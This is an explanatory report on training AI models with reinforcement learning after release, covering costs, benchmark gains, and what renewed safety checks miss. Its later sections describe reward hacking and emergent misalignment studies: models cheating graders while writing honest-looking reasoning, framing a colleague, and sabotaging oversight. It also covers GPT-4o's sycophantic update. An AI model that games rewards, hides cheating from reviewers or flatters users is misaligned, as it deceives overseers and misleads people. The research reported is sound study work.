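# Reinforcement learning applied after an AI model has been certified or released

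## What does it mean to train a released model further, and what has been checked by then?

The behaviour of an AI model depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training software adjusts. These can still be changed after release. The developer can continue training the model, a customer can pay the developer to train it on the customer's own tasks, and if the weights are open, meaning that anyone may download them, anyone with the hardware can train it too. Tests, reports and certificates describe the weights as they were when somebody examined them. An *initial check* is any such examination before release, and a *renewed check* repeats all or part of it because the model has changed. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of later training that can turn a model that mostly answers questions into one that is good at long tasks on a computer.

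*Mage-VL-Cowork* (Microsoft's Mage Team, 2026) documents a change of this sort. The team started with an unfinished version of a small model that takes in images and text. In tests, it was poor at the skills that computer work requires: finding things on a screen, reasoning before acting, and issuing tool calls, which are structured commands for other software to carry out. It mostly gave short, direct replies, which the team calls an "answer-machine tendency". An assessor who examined the model at that point could fairly have passed it as a question-answering tool. After five stages of training, it could operate a desktop with mouse, keyboard and command line, and it scored 66.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks on which humans score 72.4%.

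RL was the last of the five stages. The model scored 45.56% after learning to imitate recorded mouse-and-keyboard work, 55.84% after further imitation that mixed in code, and 66.0% after RL. So most of the final score came from imitation, and RL added about ten points.

The team started with an unfinished checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), not a released product, so the case shows more about what the method can do than about what happens in the market. But a released model improved by a similar amount. In the team's comparison table, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 41.8%, and a version that the ScaleCUA project trained further scores 68.7%. The team took both scores from others' reports, so the test conditions may differ somewhat.

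### How the training works

Developers build a language model in two phases. The first, pre-training, is a large run on general data. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes pre-training as a form of imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a fixed body of text, much of it from the web. The second phase, post-training, is all later training of the same weights. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses.

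Post-training has no natural end. The developer might run one round a week before release and somebody else might run another a year after it, but both are technically the same operation on the same kind of file.

RL does without the examples of good responses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets out a loop of three steps:

1. The model produces several responses to the same prompt.
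2. A grader, which is a program or another model, gives each response a number.
3. The training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

Then the loop starts again with the altered model.

How large a shift each response causes depends on the algorithm. Microsoft's team used a common one called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

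advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage raises the probability of the choices the model made in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 twice and 0 six times. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the group provides no information for training. This is why OpenAI warns customers that RL cannot improve a model whose success rate is 0%.

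Finding in an initial check that a model *rarely* completes a task is much less reassuring than finding that it never does, because RL needs occasional successes to learn from. The Mage Team deliberately made use of this by measuring success rates on its 1,988 training tasks beforehand, then directing more attempts to tasks at the edge of what the model could already do. Each weight update used eight attempts at each of 96 tasks, or 768 attempts in total.

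### What makes reinforcement learning agentic

In the RL that developers first applied to language models, an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. In agentic RL, an episode can have many steps. In Zhang and colleagues' formal version, the model at each step *t* sees part of the state of its environment and takes an action, which may be text or a tool call. The action can change the environment, and the model then sees the result. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole sequence, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], instead of the expected score of a single response, E[r(a)]. Here R is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In practice, most of the reward often comes at the end, when the task has either succeeded or failed.

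An invented example shows the parts.

- **Task:** add up the unpaid March invoices in a folder and enter the total in cell B2 of a spreadsheet.
- **Rollout** (one complete attempt): the model lists the folder, opens eleven files, counts a credit note as an invoice, rechecks the sum, corrects it, types 1,840 into B2, saves the file and stops.
- **Grader:** a short program that opens the saved spreadsheet and returns 1 if B2 holds 1,840, and 0 otherwise.
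- **Score:** 1. A different rollout, in which the model types the right number but never saves, scores 0.

When only the outcome is scored, the update makes every choice in the successful rollout more likely, including both the mistake with the credit note and its correction. The grader checks only one cell, so the model would still have scored 1 if it had deleted all the paid invoices to make the sum easier.

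Real graders are often about this simple. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ComputerRL*, gave a reward of 1 to each correctly formatted action that contributed to a solved desktop task, and 0 to every action in a failed attempt. Writing such a rule for every task is slow, and some developers now use a model as the judge. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, had a vision-language model judge from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had finished the task. They corrected the reward statistically for the judge's errors. Success rates rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained model, and by 5.1 points over training on the judge's uncorrected decisions. Grading from screenshots lets a trainer use new software without writing a test for it by hand.

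RL adds to what a model learns by imitation. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which copies sequences of actions from another source, with agentic RL, in which the model learns from situations its own actions have created, including its mistakes. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains open-weight models to use graphical interfaces, uses both. Imitation teaches the model to issue valid commands, find the right spot on the screen and choose a sensible next action. RL then improves its ability to plan far ahead, keep track of what has happened so far and recover from errors, which are roughly the skills an agent needs to work on a task unattended.

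### Who can do it

The cases differ in who holds the weights and who chooses the tasks.

A developer that keeps training its own model controls both. Lai and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Z.AI, trained one of Z.AI's open chat models, GLM-4-9B-0414, on successful desktop sessions from other models and then applied RL. The resulting model scored 48.1% on the original OSWorld benchmark, a leading score in August 2025 but a modest one now. A developer can do this without outsiders knowing that a new round of training has taken place.

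In a reinforcement fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights and runs the training, while the customer supplies the tasks and the grader, and so decides what the model is rewarded for. OpenAI extended its service to agents in 2025. In a conference talk, *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (AI Engineer, 2025), Will Hang and Cathy Zhou of OpenAI explained that the model calls the customer's tools over the internet during training, and that the customer's server returns a score after each rollout. Hang said this was the first time OpenAI had let its models interact with the outside world during training. OpenAI is now winding the platform down. New users can no longer join, but existing users can start training jobs for some months yet, and the models they have trained will stay in service until OpenAI retires the base models.

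Once the weights are open, a third party can hold a copy and choose the tasks too. It needs no permission beyond the licence, and the original developer may never hear about it. *OS-Helix* (2026) starts from Alibaba's downloadable Qwen3.5-27B. On WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of tasks in Microsoft Windows, the original weights scored 56.41% when given both mouse control and code. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to 57.95%, and RL raised it to 63.87%. Most of the gain came from RL, the reverse of the Microsoft case, though the total gain was also much smaller because Qwen3.5 was already a capable agent. The Mage Team describes a setup for its RL stage with 32 high-end graphics processors and 70 ordinary server machines, which a company can rent. Under EU law, a company that modifies a model in this way can become its provider, with a provider's duties, and some US rules also cover modified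 models.

### What "certified" can mean in December 2026

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general certificate for AI models. Developers publish their own reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually at release. The EU AI Act provides for conformity assessments, in which the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring, shows that it meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Some of these assessments involve an outside body. Government institutes also test some models before release, by agreement with the developer.

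A conformity assessment covers a whole system with an intended purpose, while a developer's report or a government test usually covers one version of one model. The term "certified model" today refers to one of these or to a scheme that does not exist yet.

### Why it matters most to proposals for tools without agents

Several such schemes have been proposed. Later training poses the greatest problem for those that would allow AI tools but restrict autonomous agents, because a system's legal treatment would depend on its lacking autonomy, which later training can add.

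Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, considers AI systems most dangerous when they are highly capable, general and autonomous. He would hold back systems with all three properties until their makers can guarantee that they are safe and controllable, and allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one, to develop under lighter rules. Under his proposed tiers, a system strong in two of the properties needs registration before training and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough) before deployment. A system strong in all three needs government approval before training starts. If a general, expert-level model only answers questions, a round of agentic RL could move it up a tier by making it more autonomous, without adding to its knowledge of chemistry or law.

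Aguirre partly anticipates this. His definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people can *easily make* autonomous, and his lighter liability for passive systems applies only if they would remain passive under modest modification. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Asking whether a model would stay passive after modification is a better test than looking only at how it behaves today, but the result depends heavily on what counts as "modest". Training on two thousand tasks with a rented cluster might count if the model is already halfway to being an agent, but Microsoft's five stages, with more than 300,000 recorded demonstrations, hardly would. An assessor who took the wording strictly would have to try training the model before passing it, and might pass very few general models.

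Yoshua Bengio's proposal depends even more directly on how a model is trained. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers that worry them, so removing one would largely prevent those dangers. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how probable statements are and would have no goals. On their account, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text also has no goals of its own, and typically acquires them through instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. If that is right, evaluators should look for a model's goals in its training history.

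A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that updates may depend on a fixed dataset and on prior assumptions, but never on what happens in the world after the system gives an answer. They state that this excludes RL whose reward induces a preference about future states of the world. They prove that, under this condition and several others, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. The intuition is that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, predictors with such errors are rare, and nothing in the training selects for them.

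A grader that inspects a spreadsheet after the model has edited it rewards a state of the world, even if a small one, so a single later round of agentic RL violates the proof's condition. The proof remains valid, but it no longer covers the weights in use. A certificate based on the declared recipe would still accurately describe how the original weights were trained, but it would give an inspector no assurance about the current ones.

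There are easier ways than retraining to turn such a system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a Scientist AI could be "turned into an agent, intentionally or inadvertently". In their example, the weights stay the same, and outside software repeatedly queries the system about what an agent would do to reach a goal, then carries out the answer. They propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that blocks answers whose estimated risk of harm is too high. This may help while the developer runs the whole system, but it is much less useful against somebody who holds the weights and can leave the guardrail out. In its 2026 statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, acknowledges that the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

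Bengio now proposes building agents as well as tools. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin raised the old criticism that an oracle of this kind would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that he now wants to do the conversion himself, by training the honest predictor into an agent with a modified method that would keep the same kind of guarantee. This agent would be more useful to the companies now building agents, but its guarantee would still hold only if nobody had since trained its weights in some other way.

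## How far can later reinforcement learning change what the initial check measured?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model. A few weeks later it released DeepSeek-R1, which scored twice as high in competition mathematics. Both models come from the same pre-trained weights, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they differ only in their post-training, and the company has published what that cost. A smaller experiment from July 2025, DeepSWE, similarly used post-training to improve an agent that repairs software. Newer models have long since surpassed R1 and DeepSWE, but these two are still worth studying because their developers reported the starting point, the tasks, the hardware and the result.

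### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying RL to V3-Base without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The tasks were questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. A maths answer had to match the reference answer, and code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for writing its reasoning in a marked-off space before the answer, but did not score the reasoning itself.

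Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Over that run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages: supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand cleaned-up reasoning examples, a round of RL, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

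| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
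| IFEval | Following format instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The gains are very uneven. V3 and R1 differed by about two points on general knowledge, while R1's maths score was double V3's. R1-Zero was about 40 points worse than V3 at following format instructions, so RL on a narrow set of tasks can leave a model weaker elsewhere.

Some AIME 2024 problems may have been on the web before DeepSeek collected its training data. The company therefore also tested both models on the 2025 competition, which took place after the training. V3 solved 3.3 of the 15 problems on average and R1 solved 11.3, so most of the improvement did not come from having seen the problems in training.

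R1 could not yet use tools such as search engines, though DeepSeek said an RL environment for tool use would not be hard to build. DeepSeek had also run little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. This probably explains R1's small gain on SWE-bench Verified.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same cluster. Including 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek first disclosed this figure in the *Nature* version of its paper, and that it came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The figure also excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on other chips.

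### DeepSWE: six days on 64 chips

*DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project of the cloud company Together AI and the Agentica research team, is closer to the subject here because it trained a released model to act. The project started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B and used only RL to train it. The model received about 4,500 real programming problems, each in its own isolated copy of the software. It had four tools, for running commands, searching the code, editing files and submitting the finished work. It earned a reward of 1 if its changes passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

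After about 200 reinforcement learning updates, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42.2%. Each update used 512 attempts, eight at each of 64 problems. The team had removed training problems that came from the same software projects as the test.

Those scores are for single attempts. When the model made 16 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 71% of the problems. The team's system, which chose among the attempts using automatically written tests and a second model trained to judge patches, scored 59%. Together AI called that a record for open-weight models, although in its own comparison a smaller model, Devstral-Small, scored higher on single attempts, at 46.6%.

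The run used 64 Nvidia H100 chips for six days, or 9,216 chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18,000, not counting the ordinary servers that ran the programming environments. A small company could afford this. An initial check that had recorded Qwen3-32B's 23% would have been badly out of date within a week.

The model's working habits changed as well. Together AI describes it considering unusual inputs and running a project's existing tests to check that a fix hadn't broken anything. It wrote about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word) of reasoning when looking for the cause of a bug, and 100 to 200 before a routine step. The team presents these observations as anecdotes, and the training included no reward specifically for these habits.

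Several variations failed. On two other collections of programming problems, the model often failed all its attempts at a problem, and training brought little improvement. When the team first taught Qwen3-32B to imitate Anthropic's Claude models and then applied RL, scores had not changed after 100 updates. RL also did little for the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The $18,000 therefore covers only the run that worked, not the search for suitable tasks and settings.

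### Results from 2026

Developers have since improved both the tasks and the graders. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for automatically building programming environments on a very large scale. Agentic RL in these environments raised the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, another open-weight Alibaba model, from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The team also applied the method to Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which then scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

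*SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that the same 30-billion-parameter starting model scores 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning and RL, and 71.2% when the agent also searches among alternatives while it works. DeepSWE had reached 42.2% and 59% nine months earlier with a model of similar size.

It is harder to tell how much of the 63.5% came from RL. *SWE-TRACE* reports that its 4-billion-parameter agent beats the RL version of an earlier project, SWE-Master, by 5.5 points and the supervised version by 11.3, which implies that RL added about six points to SWE-Master's small model. OS-Helix also gained about six points from RL, and Microsoft's Mage model gained ten. DeepSWE, which started from a model with no specialised training for the job, gained 19. These results come from different benchmarks and models, but it makes sense that RL adds less when imitation has already taught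 the model to behave as an agent.

A renewed check could also get the size of the change wrong if it uses a different harness from the one used in training. A harness is the software that passes an agent's commands to the computer and returns the results. *ReTerm* (2026) presents a training recipe that teaches command-line agents to recover from errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the recipe raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 20.2% to 34.8% in the harness used for training. In three other harnesses, the gain was between 6.7 and 12.4 points. Much of the improvement therefore carries over, but an assessor with a different harness could measure less than half of it. The same may well be true of agentic RL, which also takes place inside one harness.

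### Why it can cost so little, and why it often costs more

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training. The 147,000 chip-hours used for R1 equal about 5% of V3's total. This is far below the one-third of original compute at which EU guidance treats someone who modifies a model as a provider.

RL takes little compute here mostly because the model already gained the knowledge it needs in pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that V3-Base had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, and RL had only to find the good ones and make them more likely. RL also involves much less text. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each (a guess for illustration), they would total 53 billion tokens. V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion,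 almost 300 times as many.

Training R1-Zero with RL nevertheless took nearly 4% as many chip-hours as pre-training. In RL, a model generates its attempts one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than processing finished text in bulk. In agentic RL, the chips may also sit idle while a program runs or a page loads. So the size of a training run can look quite different when measured in chip-hours rather than arithmetic operations.

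RL seems to need a capable enough starting model as well as occasional successes to learn from. DeepSeek's team first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but the models' answers to AIME problems grew longer and more repetitive without becoming meaningfully more accurate. Larger models did improve. Size is not the only factor, though, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% through RL, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version of the same model.

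For smaller models, imitation can be more effective than RL. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 RL updates on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which then scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When the same model was instead trained to imitate R1's written solutions, it scored 72.6%. A rule that required a new check after RL but not after imitation would miss the larger of these two changes.

Frontier developers now spend much more on RL. Post-training for DeepSeek's V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the model's total, so R1 was already a large increase. In July 2025, xAI said it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. That December, DeepSeek said that post-training for V3.2 had cost more than a tenth as much as pre-training. These larger budgets go toward further progress in models that have already made the easy gains. The first gains are no more expensive than before for someone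 who trains a downloaded model on one kind of task.

### How little of the model has to change

The trainer does not even have to alter most of the weights. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the modified model uses

W + BA

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *d* columns, and the rank *r* is small. For *d* = 4,096, the full table holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 1 has 8,192.

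*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the company Thinking Machines, found that an adapter's small size often does not limit what a model can learn through RL. Adapters matched full training even at rank 1. The explanation is that RL gives the model very little information per attempt. DeepSWE's training consisted of 200 updates of 512 attempts, or 102,400 attempts in total, and each received a 1 or a 0. Those grades amount to about 13 kilobytes of data, which even a small adapter can hold.

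Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that even full RL training had changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in the models they examined, although nothing in the training setup restricted it to those weights. The changed weights were scattered through the whole model, and their combined effect was not low-rank, unlike an adapter's.

How much an update changes a model's weights is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. A policy that exempted updates as "minor" because they changed few weights could exempt a model whose score had doubled.

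### New ability, or the old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. On one view, it makes the model do consistently what it could already do occasionally. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem cannot tell the two apart. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is

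1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

If RL raised the single-attempt success rate to 60%, the model would appear much more capable, even though it could already solve nearly all these problems given enough attempts.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. This suggests that RL had concentrated the models on solutions they already tended to produce and eliminated some rarer ones.

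Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result the same year in a project called ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest. The longer training and more varied tasks may explain the different result, in which case the two findings are compatible.

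DeepSeek's experiments partly support both views. DeepSeek explains that RL works because V3-Base could already generate plausible solutions, which fits the first view. On the other hand, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait", which the model uses to interrupt itself and reconsider, hardly occurred early in R1-Zero's training and became frequent only after about 8,000 updates. DeepSeek also had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8%. The comparison is weaker evidence than the gap in scores suggests, because GPT-4o is a different model and a majority vote ignores a right answer that turns up only once or twice.

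If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, an assessor can estimate what later training might achieve by giving the model hundreds of attempts at each task during the initial check and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If long RL runs create new abilities, later training could exceed that estimate, but the estimate would still be a better warning than a single-attempt score.

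Later reinforcement learning can make an agent more autonomous without teaching it new skills, by making it more reliable at the ones it has. Suppose a job has 50 steps and every step must go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in about 60%. An employer could now let it work unsupervised, so a check that measures autonomy should count that as a change.

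### Do the safety results survive?

The size of the change depends greatly on which safety test is repeated. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results on 1,120 questions that the company wrote in Chinese and English about subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. GPT-4o judged the answers and rated 17.6% of V3's and 25.2% of R1's as unsafe. When the company combined questions with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the unsafe rates rose to 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. On a broader test in 50 languages, the two models had almost the same safety score, 75.3% for V3 and 74.2% for R1.

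R1 did worse than V3 under jailbreaks even though DeepSeek had trained it to be safe. R1's second round of RL included a reward for harmless answers, given by a grader trained on 106,000 labelled examples. But the comparison cannot establish that RL caused the difference, because the two models were trained separately from the same base model, and R1 went through different supervised fine-tuning as well as more RL. Part of the difference may come from R1's visible reasoning. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0% for safety when the judge saw its reasoning and 58.0% when the judge saw only the final answer, compared with 67.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

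All these figures are for the models without any external filter. DeepSeek's own service adds one, which scans for risky keywords and then uses V3 to review the conversation. With the filter, R1's rate of unsafe answers fell to 8.5% on ordinary questions and 4.3% under jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter. Further training can also remove a model's refusals, and DeepSeek lists this kind of damage among the risks of publishing weights.

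### Training with a bad grader

OpenAI has studied what happens when the grader rewards bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used RL to train the company's reasoning model o3-mini in four narrow areas: programming, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded accurate answers, and another rewarded inaccurate answers or insecure code. The team then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The team counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

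The models rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned on the unrelated questions as training went on. This is called emergent misalignment, because nobody trained the models to behave badly on those questions. Some of these models adopted another persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy". The misalignment was much stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, so the original safety training gave some protection.

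It is surprising that RL had this effect, because the model's only training signal was a score. In earlier experiments, models had learned from thousands of written examples of bad answers, which might have conveyed a malicious tone as well as the errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model probably already contains some representation of a badly behaved character, learned in pre-training, and that rewarding one kind of bad answer is enough to bring it out.

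The researchers' main remedy was a small amount of further fine-tuning. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misalignment on the 44 questions fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours did not return fully to their original level. The model had also become misaligned through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment does not establish that the same remedy would repair a model misaligned by RL.

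### When the model cheats the grader

Reward hacking is a more common danger than a grader that rewards wrong answers, which few honest developers would write. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what the trainer wanted. DeepSeek saw a mild case when it rewarded R1 for answers that another model judged helpful. The reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell, so the company used this kind of reward only in the last 400 updates.

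It is less clear whether reward hacking makes a model misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it does. They used the coding environments in which the company trains its own products, and taught models about possible hacks either in the prompt or through invented documents added to the training text. Models that then learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

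The UK AI Security Institute has tried to reproduce this with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. They trained the models by RL on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one arm, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model *not* to use them. In another, the models were first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers about the loopholes, and the prompt didn't mention the loopholes.

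All four models learned to cheat in the first arm, despite the instruction. In the second, only the Olmo models did. Misalignment was much less consistent. Averaged over the institute's tests, the worst runs in the first arm gave misaligned responses about 4% to 6% of the time. In the second arm, the figures for the Olmo models ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which one small Olmo model reached 65%.

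Some of the misalignment was not due to cheating. The small Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers closed the loopholes and otherwise trained it in the same way. In two of the four models, training on the invented documents raised misalignment before any RL, which Anthropic had not found in its own model. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned. Reward hacking can evidently lead to other bad behaviour, but on this evidence nobody could predict from the training setup how much it will do so in a given model.

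Anthropic's remedies include inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is allowed so that it does not learn to associate cheating with being bad. The British team also tried this. A reader commenting on the work of Golechha and colleagues noticed that the prompt inviting the model to cheat was associated with the highest average misalignment, apparently the opposite of Anthropic's result, but also that the error bars were wide. The remedy needs further tests on open models before anyone relies on it.

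To keep a retrained model close to the one that passed the initial check, trainers often add a penalty, written β, that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the original. In the larger Olmo model, Golechha and colleagues found that a higher penalty more often produced reasoning that did not match the action. The model wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated, so an assessor who relied on reading its reasoning would have missed the cheating.

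Repeating the original safety questions after further training may not reveal new misalignment. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks. Its misalignment score on their 44-question test was 0%, but it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The team had used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to identify one feature associated with toxic characters in fiction and online text. This feature was more active in the cheating model than before the training. In their other experiments, it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The comparison requires access to the model's internal activity before and after training, which an outside assessor usually has only if the weights are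 open or the developer cooperates.

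## When a developer keeps training its own released model, who checks it again?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see there was a problem, and over the next two days it restored the previous version.

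GPT-4o had been on the market for almost a year by then, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. No outside body had to approve the update. OpenAI tested it, and most of the results were good.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed within days and describes the training and the tests.

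OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. The RL stage combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether it fitted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

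To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the reward, the honest reply wins by 0.78 to 0.69. If each signal counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and RL makes flattering replies more common.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes through answers that exploit the quirks of the people judging them. By that description, sycophancy is a kind of reward hacking in which users are the graders.

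OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before the full release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style |
| Safety tests | These mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide |
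| A/B test, which compares two versions on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings, so the model was likely to do well on them.

OpenAI also had tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it ran them only on models that might be among the most capable. These tests would have been unlikely to detect flattery anyway.

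OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, even though a few experts were uneasy. It later called this the wrong decision. Late on the Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that had published the new weights could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

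OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

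The training was ordinary rather than agentic RL, since it involved no tools or long tasks. But it is the best-documented case of a developer repeating much of its initial check on a retrained model and still missing the change. More testing of the same sort would not have helped, because the developer's checks did not include a test for that change.

### Under EU law, it is still the same model

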